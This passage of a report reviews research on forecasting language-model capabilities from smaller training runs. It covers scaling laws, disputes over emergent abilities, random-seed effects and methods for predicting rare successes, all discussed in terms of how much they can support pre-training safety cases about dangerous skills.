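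An average is of limited use in an inability argument, because a reviewer wants to know whether the model can do a specific dangerous task. A forecast could be very accurate for the model's average on 17 ordinary tests and still be far off for that task. Gadre's team also chose those tests because small models already scored well above chance on them, which small models may not do on a test of a dangerous skill.

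Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, separately examined all 46 tests from that study. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then climbed steeply.

The 39% may understate how many tests are predictable. Lourie's team counted a test as predictable only if a simple transformation turned its trend into a straight line, so they classed S-shaped trends as irregular, although the two-step method is designed to handle them. Most of the models were also very small, and a larger range of models might have revealed a trend on some tests.

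Scores on the same test can change regularly with scale in one group's experiments and irregularly in another's. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell as scale increased in the models from Gadre's team, but followed a clean trend in models that a second group had trained on some of the same data. The two groups used different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer options. The choice of text for measuring the loss could also reverse which of two training datasets looked better. In January 2026, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* still described reliably predicting test scores as a challenge.

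### Predicting scores directly from compute

If the conversion from loss to score causes so much trouble, a forecaster could leave out the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a study from Apple, fitted scores directly to training compute with a simple formula:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is the share of correct answers, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing scores zero. C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each test. For example, if each tenfold increase in compute halves the left-hand side, a model that scores 50% would score 71% after one increase and 84% after two.

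The team trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks, including mathematics and programming. They fitted the formula to the runs that used less compute, then predicted scores for the rest, which used up to 6.7 times as much. The error averaged 2.0 points and ranged from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Two-step forecasts from the same runs had about three times the error of the direct ones. According to the team, this is because the second step amplifies errors from the first.

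Bhagia and colleagues had also tried to predict test scores without first predicting the loss, but their average errors were more than 30 points. The results probably differ because Bhagia's team fitted seven constants to the final results of 16 models, while Krajewski's team fitted only two constants to many more runs, all with the same ratio of data to model size.

A factor of 6.7 is also a short extrapolation compared with the 80 to 200 of the model ladders or the 3,800 of Llama 3. A developer planning a run ten times larger than its last one might find that adequate, but the comparison doesn't show which method would do better over a longer extrapolation. The researchers also excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, and caution that they did not calculate calibrated prediction intervals. A reviewer therefore has an average error from this study but no expected range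 for the next result.

Krajewski and colleagues adapted the formula to predict how often at least one of several attempts at a programming problem succeeds. This is useful for a safety case because an attacker can try more than once. The average error was 2.8 points on larger runs and more attempts than they had used for the fit.

In a later comparison, predicting scores directly from compute had almost no advantage over predicting them from loss. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) used early checkpoints from a single run of a 7-billion-parameter model to predict its scores at the end, after about 18 times as much training. Across ten tests, forecasts from loss were off by 5.9 points on average, and forecasts from compute, using a type of S-curve that Owen had used in 2024, were off by 5.5.

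The team's own method missed by only 2.4. It measures how well the model predicts each word of an expert's written solution to the test problems. This is much more closely tied to the task than ordinary loss is. But the data came from a run already under way, and the researchers leave open whether the method can extrapolate from small models to large ones.

### What separates good forecasts from bad ones

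Four tests appear in three of these studies, so we can compare how predictable each was. The numbers below are errors in percentage points.

| Test | Model ladder, 7 and 13 billion parameters (80 and 200 times the compute) | Direct fit (up to 6.7 times) | Single run, from loss (18 times) | Single run, from compute (18 times) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 10.4 and 11.1 | 0.7 | 13.1 | 7.1 |
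| ARC-Easy | 8.0 and 10.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 and 2.1 | 3.0 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| PIQA | 0.8 and 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 6.8 |

How predictable a test is depends partly on how the forecast is made. HellaSwag was one of the easiest tests to predict with the ladder and one of the hardest to predict along a single run, while ARC-Easy was nearly the reverse. A reviewer therefore shouldn't accept a forecast just because other researchers predicted the same test well. The developer needs to backtest its forecasting method with its own training recipe and way of running the test.

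A developer also needs to choose its forecasting method before it sees the model's actual score. When Bhagia and colleagues replaced the task loss with ordinary loss on web text, their errors on ARC-Challenge fell from 10 and 11 points to 0.9 and 2.5, but their errors on HellaSwag rose to 3.7 and 4.7. They could see which loss worked better for each test because the large models already existed. A developer that tries several methods in a backtest and reports only the best one will make its forecasts look more accurate than they are.

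The gap in scale between the small runs and the target model matters at least as much for forecasting scores as for forecasting loss, so saving money on the small runs can make a forecast useless as evidence. The best forecast in Gadre and colleagues had an error of 0.05%, but the error was 10.6% without one medium-sized model of 1.4 billion parameters. When Bhagia's team shrank their ladder of small models from 3.2% of the smaller target's compute to 0.1%, the MMLU error rose from about 1% of the true score to about 12%.

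The developer can partly check in advance which tests will be hard to predict. Bhagia's team measured how much the task loss on each test varied over the last ten checkpoints of their largest small model. For the 7-billion-parameter target, this variation had a correlation of 0.82 with the error in converting loss to accuracy. Small tests are a particular risk. OpenBookQA has 500 questions, compared with more than 14,000 for MMLU, and had errors of 4 to 5 points. Tests of dangerous skills are often expensive to write, so they may well be small too.

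Small runs also need careful tuning. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and varied settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each model size, they could not fit a usable scaling law even for loss, and they needed 256 to fit an accurate one. Larger models were less sensitive to these settings, so the smallest proxy runs need the most extensive search.

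The training data must also stay the same, which is a harder condition for a frontier developer to meet. Lourie's 2026 study relies on earlier evidence that models with equal loss have equal abilities, whatever their size or design, provided they learned from the same data. When models learned from different data, loss is a poor guide to their scores. Patel and colleagues ranked 18 models from six families by their loss on ordinary web text and compared the ranking with their scores on difficult reasoning tests. The average correlation was 0.36. Better data has been a major source of progress in pretraining, so a developer will often want to change its data between one model and the next. A curve fitted to the old model may then convert the new model's loss into the wrong score.

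Even with the data fixed, models with equal loss may get different test scores. The ByteDance study *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that, on a set of exam questions, smaller models could outscore larger ones with the same training loss. On GSM8K, models whose learning rate fell during training always scored worse than models with a constant learning rate at the same loss. These results conflict with the evidence Lourie's team relies on. Part of the explanation may be that Xu's team used loss on the training data, which also reflects how well a model has memorised that data.

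Xu's team responded by forecasting scores from compute while accounting for the mix of easy and hard questions within a test. They had each small model attempt every question 100 times, grouped questions whose success rates grew similarly, and fitted a separate curve to each group. Their forecasts for a model with 70 billion parameters had an average error of 1.55% over eight benchmarks, one of the best results so far.

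The small models showed no usable trend on some groups of questions, often because the questions were too hard for them. Xu and colleagues left those groups out of the curve fitting and estimated the full score from the score on the remaining questions, assuming the two would keep rising together. That is reasonable for an ordinary benchmark, but in a test of dangerous skills, the questions that no small model can answer may be the ones that matter most to a reviewer.

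## Do capabilities jump as models grow?

A forecaster has no trend to extend from small models on questions like those Xu and colleagues left out. A larger model may fail on them too, or it may answer most of them correctly. Researchers call the second outcome emergence, and since 2022 they have argued about whether it is a real property of models or a product of how people score them. An inability argument made before training depends heavily on the answer, because smaller models' failures are weak evidence if the next model can suddenly succeed.

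### The evidence for jumps

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They add that nobody could have predicted it just by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They plotted published scores from several families of language models against training compute, looking for scores that stayed at chance over a wide range of compute and then rose well above chance.

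One of their curves shows scores on short arithmetic problems. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several tenfold increases in compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10²³, so a forecaster who used one family's threshold to predict the other's would have been off by a factor of five.

Another example is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause and proposed trying a different kind of model. But Google's PaLM later did better than guessing without that change, using about five times as much compute as the largest models that had failed. The developers' explanation was reasonable, and a reviewer might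 well have accepted it in an inability argument.

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a 2022 paper from Anthropic, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues pointed out that a developer can predict a model's overall loss quite well without knowing which abilities will come with it. They compared this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than conditions on a particular day. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model learns to predict, so its score can change a lot while the overall loss hardly moves. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion-parameter model got 8% right and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. They warned that harmful abilities might appear in the same way.

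They also point out that people may not discover an ability until someone asks for it. A developer can forecast scores only on existing tests, so it has no curve for a skill that nobody has thought to test.

### All-or-nothing scoring

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a task needs ten correct steps, and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. The model then completes the task with probability p¹⁰.

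| Accuracy per step | Average number of wrong steps | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.97 | 0.3 | 74% |

A researcher who counts wrong steps sees steady progress as models grow, but would see almost nothing at first and then a steep climb if they counted only completed tasks. The same applies to tokens. If the loss on each token falls smoothly as models grow, the probability of the right token, e^(−loss), rises smoothly. But the chance of getting n tokens in a row right is roughly e^(−n × loss), which, for large n, stays near zero until the loss is very low.

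A small test makes the jump look sharper. A model with a per-step accuracy of 0.5 completes about one task in a thousand, so on a test of 100 tasks it would score zero about nine times out of ten and appear to have no ability.

Schaeffer's team tested this account on GPT-3 models of different sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Performance showed the familiar jump when they counted only fully correct answers, but improved smoothly with size when they counted the wrong tokens in the same answers. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest models got more answers fully right than chance would explain.

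They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that had supplied many of the claimed cases. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed there appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match with the right answer, and the other only if the model ranks the right option first. BIG-Bench's tests, roughly 40 scoring methods and 10 model families can also be combined in tens of thousands of ways, so some combinations will show a jump by chance.

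The team also created apparent jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to reconstruct pictures, and the average error fell gradually as the networks grew. When they instead counted the pictures reconstructed to within a fixed error, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

The addition scores from Ganguli and colleagues partly fit this account. If each answer had three digits and the model got each one right independently, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% of digits correct. The share of correct digits rises more gradually than the scores, but it still rises quickly between the last two models.

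### When the dangerous task is all-or-nothing

Even when a jump in scores comes from the scoring method, the danger can jump too. Someone attempting a ten-step cyberattack may gain nothing from nine correct steps, so the all-or-nothing score is the relevant one. If a model's accuracy per step rises from 0.8 to 0.97, the attacker's chance of completing all ten steps rises from 11% to 74%.

The scoring argument may give forecasters a way to predict that rise. A developer could measure small models' accuracy on each step, extrapolate it to the planned model and calculate the chance of completing the whole task. But someone must first identify the steps and write a test for each. Schaeffer's team had an easy case, because anyone can check the digits of a sum. A list of the steps in making a biological weapon might be incomplete, and if every small model failed at one step, the developer would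 again have no trend to extrapolate.

Another difficulty, according to Barnett and Thiergart, is that a model with only some of the skills a dangerous task needs may pick up the others from material in its prompt. A developer that tested each step without that material would underestimate the model.

The calculation also magnifies errors in the predicted accuracy per step. If the developer predicts 0.90 and the true figure is 0.93, the chance of completing ten steps is 48% instead of 35%. For a task with fifty steps, an accuracy of 0.97 per step gives a success rate of about 22%, and 0.99 gives about 60%, so an error of two percentage points would put the forecast off by nearly a factor of three.

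An attacker who can retry can succeed with a less capable model. With the model that succeeds 11% of the time, ten independent attempts would produce at least one success about 68% of the time. But real attempts and steps are rarely independent. A model may notice a mistake and repair it, or one misunderstanding may ruin the steps that follow. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false even for their own examples, though it reproduces the general shape of the results.

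Even a good smooth measure may not predict the score. Wei and colleagues found that loss improved on six BIG-Bench tasks while models still scored near chance, but they couldn't use the loss to predict when scores would start to rise. Schaeffer's 2024 study showed that scores on multiple-choice tests also depend on how much probability the model assigns to the wrong answers.

### Abilities that appear below a certain loss

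Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for jumps by comparing models by pretraining loss instead of size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested checkpoints on 12 benchmarks. Models of different sizes scored about the same when they had the same loss.

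On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, all three models stayed at chance until their loss reached about 2.2, then began to improve. These four were the exam collections MMLU and C-Eval and the English and Chinese versions of the school mathematics test GSM8K.

Smoother scoring did not remove this threshold on the two exam collections. Du's team measured the probability of the right answer and the Brier score, for which lower is better. The Brier score fell before the threshold, but not below 0.75, the score a model would get by giving all four options equal probability.

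If a developer knew the loss threshold for a dangerous skill, it could use a loss forecast to judge whether the planned run would cross it. But it can locate the threshold only after some model has crossed it. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each, and all of them stayed close to chance on the four harder benchmarks. A forecaster with only those models would have seen no sign that a threshold was approaching. The figure of 2.2 wouldn't apply to another developer's models, because loss depends on the training text and the tokenizer.

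The underlying abilities also may not have jumped. The two mathematics tests give credit only for an exactly right answer, and the team did not try smoother scores, so all-or-nothing scoring might explain those jumps. On the exams, the models may only have been learning the lettered answer format, which most small models cannot handle. That would be a problem for a safety case, because the models would have had some of the knowledge before their scores showed it.

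### Identical runs with different results

Every training run uses a random seed, a number that sets the model's starting weights and the order of its training data. Developers usually pick it arbitrarily. Most scaling studies train only one model of each size, so they can't show how much the seed matters.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers up to 35 digits long, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They used 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the results fell into two groups, with some models having learned a method that worked on longer numbers and others doing badly.

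As the models grew, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trained one model per size could easily have seen a jump, and the size at which it appeared would have depended partly on luck. On a similar counting task, performance improved steadily with size for some random seeds and suddenly for others.

Models also needed a minimum size to learn to add longer numbers. One-layer models never did, however wide the researchers made them. Highly successful runs first appeared at three layers, but most runs needed a larger model. The runs still fell into two groups when the researchers replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure of error.

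Training a large language model from scratch dozens of times would cost too much, so Zhao's team took two small models from the Qwen2.5 family, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training with 80 seeds. The training data mixed news with exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the data, the runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups. One group scored near zero on MMLU because the models didn't answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the level of chance. With the same data, all the runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around chance or better.

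The training losses of the 80 seeds formed a single smooth cluster rather than splitting in this way. A developer could therefore predict a run's loss very accurately and still not know whether the model would gain a particular skill.

A reviewer needs a forecast of a single run to give both the chance that the run gains a dangerous skill and its likely score if it does. Suppose 30% of runs at the planned size would gain the skill and score 80 on a test of it, while the other 70% would score 5. The average is 27.5, which no run would score. If the capability threshold is 50, a forecast of 27.5 looks safe, yet the developer has a 30% chance of producing a model that scores well above the threshold.

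A handful of failed proxy runs is weak evidence about that chance. If each run had a 5% chance of success, ten runs would all fail about 60% of the time. Ten failures in ten runs rule out only success rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence. That limit applies to models the size of those in the proxy runs, and a larger model would usually have a higher chance of success.

Nobody has shown how large this effect is at the frontier. In Zhao's experiments, larger models usually succeeded more consistently, so the seed seems to matter most for skills that a model of a given size can only just learn. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a study by van der Wal and colleagues in which abilities generally appeared at similar stages across seeds, although a few runs differed substantially. A developer may be able to ignore the seed for skills its last model already had, but it has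 less reason to do so for skills that model narrowly lacked. A safety case for the next model will often be about skills that the last one narrowly lacked.

### Sudden changes during training

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a public family of models with many saved checkpoints. They used ten seeds for each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten models with 160 million parameters did, as did all ten with 410 million. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied between seeds.

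The researchers traced the change to attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model uses to predict the next one. Before the jump, the relevant parts of the network spread their attention fairly evenly, but afterwards they concentrated it on the tokens the task required. When the researchers copied the later attention patterns into the checkpoint from just before the jump, that checkpoint recovered most of the missing performance.

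The probability of the right answer rose abruptly between neighbouring checkpoints, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the jump. This is good evidence of a real change. But each test used a single prompt, and the probability could jump at slightly different times for different prompts, so an average over many prompts might look smoother.

Other skills develop gradually. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) followed several features inside one model. The ability to distinguish moral or emotional content by a single changed word appeared suddenly, while features that depended on several words developed slowly. The paper suggests that models learn suddenly when simple word statistics are enough and gradually when they have to combine information across a sentence. Baherwani's results point the other way, since the models abruptly learned to continue a repeated sequence,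 which requires information from several tokens.

Whether a capability appears suddenly can also depend on the training setup. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), models developed their internal representation of numbers smoothly during ordinary pretraining. But when models were trained only on three-digit addition, one random seed led to a sudden improvement on unseen problems and another led to none. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), a mathematical study of how models learn to copy, finds a discontinuous drop in loss with the standard form of attention and a different kind of transition with a simplified form. So even if a skill developed smoothly under an earlier training recipe, a developer can't assume it will do so under a new one.

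Overall loss can fall smoothly even when individual abilities appear suddenly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a theory in which models learn many small units of ability, each suddenly but at different times, so that the total improves smoothly. One well-studied example of such a unit is the induction head, a part of the network that helps a model continue a pattern from earlier in its prompt. In one set of models, induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. During that period, the models became much better at using earlier text, but the overall loss curve showed only a small bump.

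The survey concludes that tests of intermediate checkpoints offer limited assurance about the finished model if a little more training can add an ability. This weakens the case for starting a training run with a poor forecast and relying on checkpoints to catch problems. A developer taking this approach would need to test often and leave some margin for abilities that might appear between tests.

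### What each side concedes

The two sides disagree less than the word "mirage" suggests. Wei and colleagues accept that all-or-nothing scoring can disguise gradual improvement, but they argue that it can't be the whole explanation, since jumps also occur on classification tasks, where the model doesn't have to get a long sequence of steps right. They also accept that the model size at which an ability emerges isn't fixed. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance although LaMDA and GPT-3 models more than twice as large had not, possibly because PaLM had better data or a better design. A compute threshold estimated from older models could therefore be too high for a new one.

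Schaeffer and colleagues claim that some of the reported cases of emergent abilities are artefacts. They explicitly do not rule out emergent abilities in language models, and they note that they could not run several of the models behind the original evidence. An article from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, was less cautious, reporting Schaeffer's view that the result could perhaps end the worry about unpredictable abilities.

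Du and colleagues argue that thresholds exist but say larger models may not reveal new ones. Zhao and colleagues agree with Wei that a model can firmly have or lack a skill. They also agree with the sceptics that something underneath changes gradually, which they identify as the probability that a run succeeds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* holds that scoring explains some jumps but not others. It leaves open which sudden changes in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

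A reviewer can evaluate a forecast before this dispute is resolved. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend forecasting with smooth measures, or with a great deal of test data if the developer prefers all-or-nothing scores. A developer has a reasonable answer to the worry about jumps if it has such a measure for a dangerous task and backtests show that the measure predicted when earlier models would start completing similar tasks. If the developer can report only that every small model scored zero, the large one could still succeed under either account.

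## Can small runs warn of a skill that small models lack?

If every small model scores zero on a dangerous task, a forecaster has no trend to extrapolate. The problem also arises with harmless skills. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, during training. Larger models improved steadily, but the scores of a model with 1 billion parameters were noisy and drifted slightly downwards. Extrapolating from the small model would have wrongly predicted that the larger models' scores would fall.

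Researchers have therefore looked for measurements that start to move while the score is still at zero.

### Counting very rare successes

A model that solves a problem once in 50,000 attempts will score zero on almost any normal test. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measures rates this low by having each model keep answering a question until an automatic check has passed one or two of its answers, or until it has made about 100,000 attempts. If the first correct answer comes on attempt 20,000, the estimated success rate is one in 20,000.

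They expected the success rate P to follow the same kind of formula that Krajewski's team later fitted to test scores, with the number of parameters N in place of compute:

−ln P = c / N^α

Suppose a model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, and each tenfold increase in size halves the negative logarithm of the success rate. The next three models, each ten times larger than the one before, would succeed 0.3%, 5.6% and 24% of the time. On a test of 100 questions, the original model and the next one would probably both score zero, although the larger one succeeds about 300 times as often.

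Hu's team trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, each series on different data. They predicted the largest model's success rates from the smaller models' results, first with one curve for the whole test and then with a separate curve for each question. For questions that the small models never got right, they used the loss on the correct answer instead of the success rate.

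| Task | True rate | Forecast from one curve | Forecast question by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| Programming, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Working out dates | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Naming a film from emoji | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

These are good forecasts of rates that an ordinary test could hardly detect. But the target model was only 1.6 times as large as the biggest model used for the forecast, and took about 2.6 times the compute. It was still bad at all the tasks, so the results don't show whether the method can predict the steep rise that would worry a reviewer.

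Results were less encouraging in a second experiment, which used eight tasks where the model has to pick up an unusual pattern from examples in its prompt. On five of them, success rates rose faster than the formula allows, so a forecast from the smaller models would have been too low. Hu and colleagues suggest that a network may contain several mechanisms for solving a task, and that a better one takes over as the model grows. They tested this only loosely, by showing that a formula with two mechanisms fitted the results better. On the other three tasks, one or both of the smallest models never succeeded, even in 100,000 attempts.

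The method also needs an easy way to check answers. A program can test whether an exploit for a software flaw works, but nobody can try out 100,000 laboratory protocols. Multiple-choice tests don't work either, because lucky guesses far outnumber the rare real successes.

### Fine-tuning small models on the task

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that fine-tuning lets weaker models perform above chance, and that with more examples, even weaker models can do so. They used this pattern to predict when a model would succeed with only a few examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning.

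They began with checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model from the public OpenLLaMA family, fine-tuned them on different numbers of examples, and fitted two formulas together:

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

E = k · (ln D)^α + C

L is the checkpoint's pretraining loss, and D is the number of fine-tuning examples. The score stays at its floor, B, until the loss falls below E, and then rises in a straight line with slope A. The second formula describes how E changes with D, using constants k, α and C. To predict the loss at which a model should start to succeed without fine-tuning, the researchers set D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt. A scaling law can then convert that loss into compute.

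Snell and colleagues tested the method on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA, and CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. The 3-billion-parameter checkpoints scored at or near chance on all four, while the family's larger models did better. The predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true loss on each test. They then removed the strongest checkpoints to see how early they could have predicted successfully. On MMLU and GSM8K, they could do so using models trained with about a quarter of the compute of the first model to succeed at the task (4.3 and 3.9 times less). On CoLA and CommonsenseQA, the difference was only 2.3 and 1.9 times.

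An error of 0.1 is also large compared with the effect of extra compute. With the refitted Hoffmann constants, quadrupling the compute of a balanced run of 10²² operations lowers the loss by only about 0.07. The comparison is rough because the models learned from different text, but a prediction could apparently count as a success even if its error were as large as the effect of the extra compute between the smaller runs and the predicted one. Many of the actual errors were much smaller than 0.1.

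The researchers also tried a harder case, the programming benchmark APPS, on which Meta's Llama 2 models solved at most 0.16% of problems. They predicted that a model trained on the same data would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of roughly 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this prediction because no such model existed.

The fine-tuned scores matter in themselves for a safety case, because an inability argument also has to cover fine-tuned models. These cross the threshold earlier than prompted models, so a developer that waited until the prompted model was predicted to succeed would wait too long.

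Snell and colleagues warn that their predictions may not carry over to a different network design or training method. They also doubt that fine-tuning on one task will work as well for AI agents, which must combine many skills. Training data does matter, since a second OpenLLaMA family, trained on different text, began to succeed on MMLU at a higher loss than the first. The method predicted which family would succeed earlier, but only after the team had fine-tuned checkpoints from both.

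### Measures that move before the score

A small model that can't solve a problem may still predict parts of a good solution. Koh and colleagues had a frontier model write out its reasoning for each test problem, then measured how well a 1-billion-parameter model predicted that text. They gave more weight to the words the frontier model was most confident about, since these tend to matter more to the solution than formatting does.

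Across six tests of reasoning and programming, this measure predicted a 13-billion-parameter model's scores with an average error of 1.4 points, compared with 3.7 for predictions from the small model's own scores. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the error was 1.5 points. But the team fitted its curves to some of the larger model's checkpoints and predicted the others, so the larger model had to exist already.

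Another of their experiments comes closer to a real forecast. The team used one dataset to work out how the measure in a 1-billion-parameter model related to the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model. They then trained a small model on a second dataset and used this relationship to predict the scores of its larger counterpart. Four of the five predictions were within 1.5 points, but the fifth, for CommonsenseQA, was 54% when the true score was 45%.

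The same study tried fine-tuned checkpoints as a signal, but they predicted less accurately than the small model's ordinary scores. The average error was 5.1 points, against 4.4 for the ordinary scores, on the four tests where the study compared them. This suggests that fine-tuning a small model once and reading off its score is not enough. It doesn't refute Snell and colleagues, who fitted a curve across many amounts of fine-tuning data.

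Patel and colleagues also combined several measures based on expert solutions to rank the 18 models that ordinary loss had ranked poorly. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true ranking. The correlation was only 0.33 for the measure from Koh's team on the same models, so a measure can work well within one training recipe and badly across several. No single measure was best on every task, so a developer has to choose one using models that can already do something similar.

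These measures can show that a small model is getting closer to an expert's solution, but not how close it has to get before it can produce one itself. To learn that, the developer needs at least one model that has the skill. Someone also has to write the expert solutions, which would be hazardous for a dangerous task. It would be more sensible to try these measures on the safer proxy tasks that a red team designs.

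A warning sign can also come from inside the network. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) studied induction, the ability to continue patterns that induction heads provide. Before models learn it, they usually develop a component that looks back at the previous token. Howe trained 30 tiny models that differed only in their random seed, and they learned induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The component appeared a median of 975 steps before induction did. An alarm based on the training loss gave only 50 steps' notice, even with the best possible threshold.

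The alarm did not go off in 15 models that Howe had made unable to learn induction. Howe then designed an artificial language in which looking at the previous token was useful for another reason, and the alarm went off in all ten models that couldn't learn the skill. Requiring a slight improvement in the behaviour itself as a second sign removed these false alarms. The method gives a warning partway through a run but doesn't forecast from one model size to another. It also requires knowing how the skill works inside the network. Researchers know this for induction but not for something like planning a cyberattack.

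### Settings that do not transfer

Developers routinely use small runs to choose their training data. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used 23 datasets to test how well the results carry over to larger models. They ranked the datasets by training models of 70 to 125 million parameters, then compared the ranking with results from models of up to 1 billion parameters, whose settings they had tuned to each dataset.

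With the usual learning rates, the correlation between the two rankings was below 0.75, and on some kinds of text it was close to zero or negative. A small change in the learning rate could reverse which of two datasets looked better for the same small model. Each dataset has its own best learning rate. Developers often train all their small models with identical settings to make the comparison fair, but this favours some datasets over others.

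When Wang's team used learning rates typically 10 to 100 times lower than usual, the correlation rose above 0.92. This helps with choosing data, but a model trained so slowly learns much less than it could. The runs that best show which dataset is better are therefore poor evidence of how capable the finished model will be, and a developer shouldn't reuse them as a forecast in a safety case.

A very small model may also fail at a task because of bad settings rather than its size. In a 2026 study, Lourie and colleagues tried random combinations of settings. Only 7.9% of them came close to the best achievable loss for models with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% for models with 134 million.

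Even with careful tuning, a long extrapolation can be uncertain enough to change a decision. When the team compared two network designs, which one looked better at large scale depended on whether the team assumed that both had the same loss floor.

### Forecasting rare behaviours of an existing model

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes another kind of forecast from Anthropic, which predicts whether a model that behaves well in a small test will misbehave once people have sent it many more requests. Because only the number of requests changes, the method can't directly predict whether a model that a developer has yet to train will have a rare skill.

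For each request in the test, the researchers estimate the probability p that the model gives a harmful answer. They then fit a straight line to the ten riskiest requests, relating −ln(−ln p) to the logarithm of the number of requests. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1% chance. The line then gives about 5% for the riskiest of 10,000 and 13% for the riskiest of 100,000. The formula has the same shape as Hu and colleagues' formula, with the number of requests in place of model size.

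The main experiments used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, the researchers mostly calculated the probability of one particular harmful answer. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 34% of forecasts underestimated the risk of the riskiest request, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

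Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares this method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. The method tests the same model it makes predictions about, whereas a forecast before training has to rely on measurements of other models. Even for an existing model, the method assumes that later requests resemble the ones in the test, but real attackers change their approach when it fails. The method could help a developer decide how to release a finished model, but it can't replace a forecast of what the model will be able to do.

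### What a positive or negative result supports

If a small model sometimes succeeds at a dangerous task, the developer has good reason to expect a larger model trained with the same recipe to succeed more often. Even a success rate far too low to be useful to an attacker casts doubt on the argument that the larger model will be unable to do the task. The developer should take this warning seriously but check it, first by ruling out lucky guesses. Hu's team removed films whose titles are common words, such as "it", because a model could name them by accident. The developer should also check whether the skill persists, since Howe found that a public 70-million-parameter model partly lost induction late in training.

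A small model's failure is much weaker evidence. If the model fails 100,000 times in a row on one question, its success rate there is probably below about 3 in 100,000. But in the made-up example above, a rate of 1 in 100,000 grew to 5.6% in a model 100 times larger. The small model may also have failed because of poor settings or an unlucky random seed, which affected some of the models that Baherwani and colleagues studied.

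Backtesting on skills that earlier models went on to gain would strengthen a negative result, but only with many examples. Snell and colleagues succeeded on all four of their tests, but a method that misses half of all new skills would still do so about 6% of the time.

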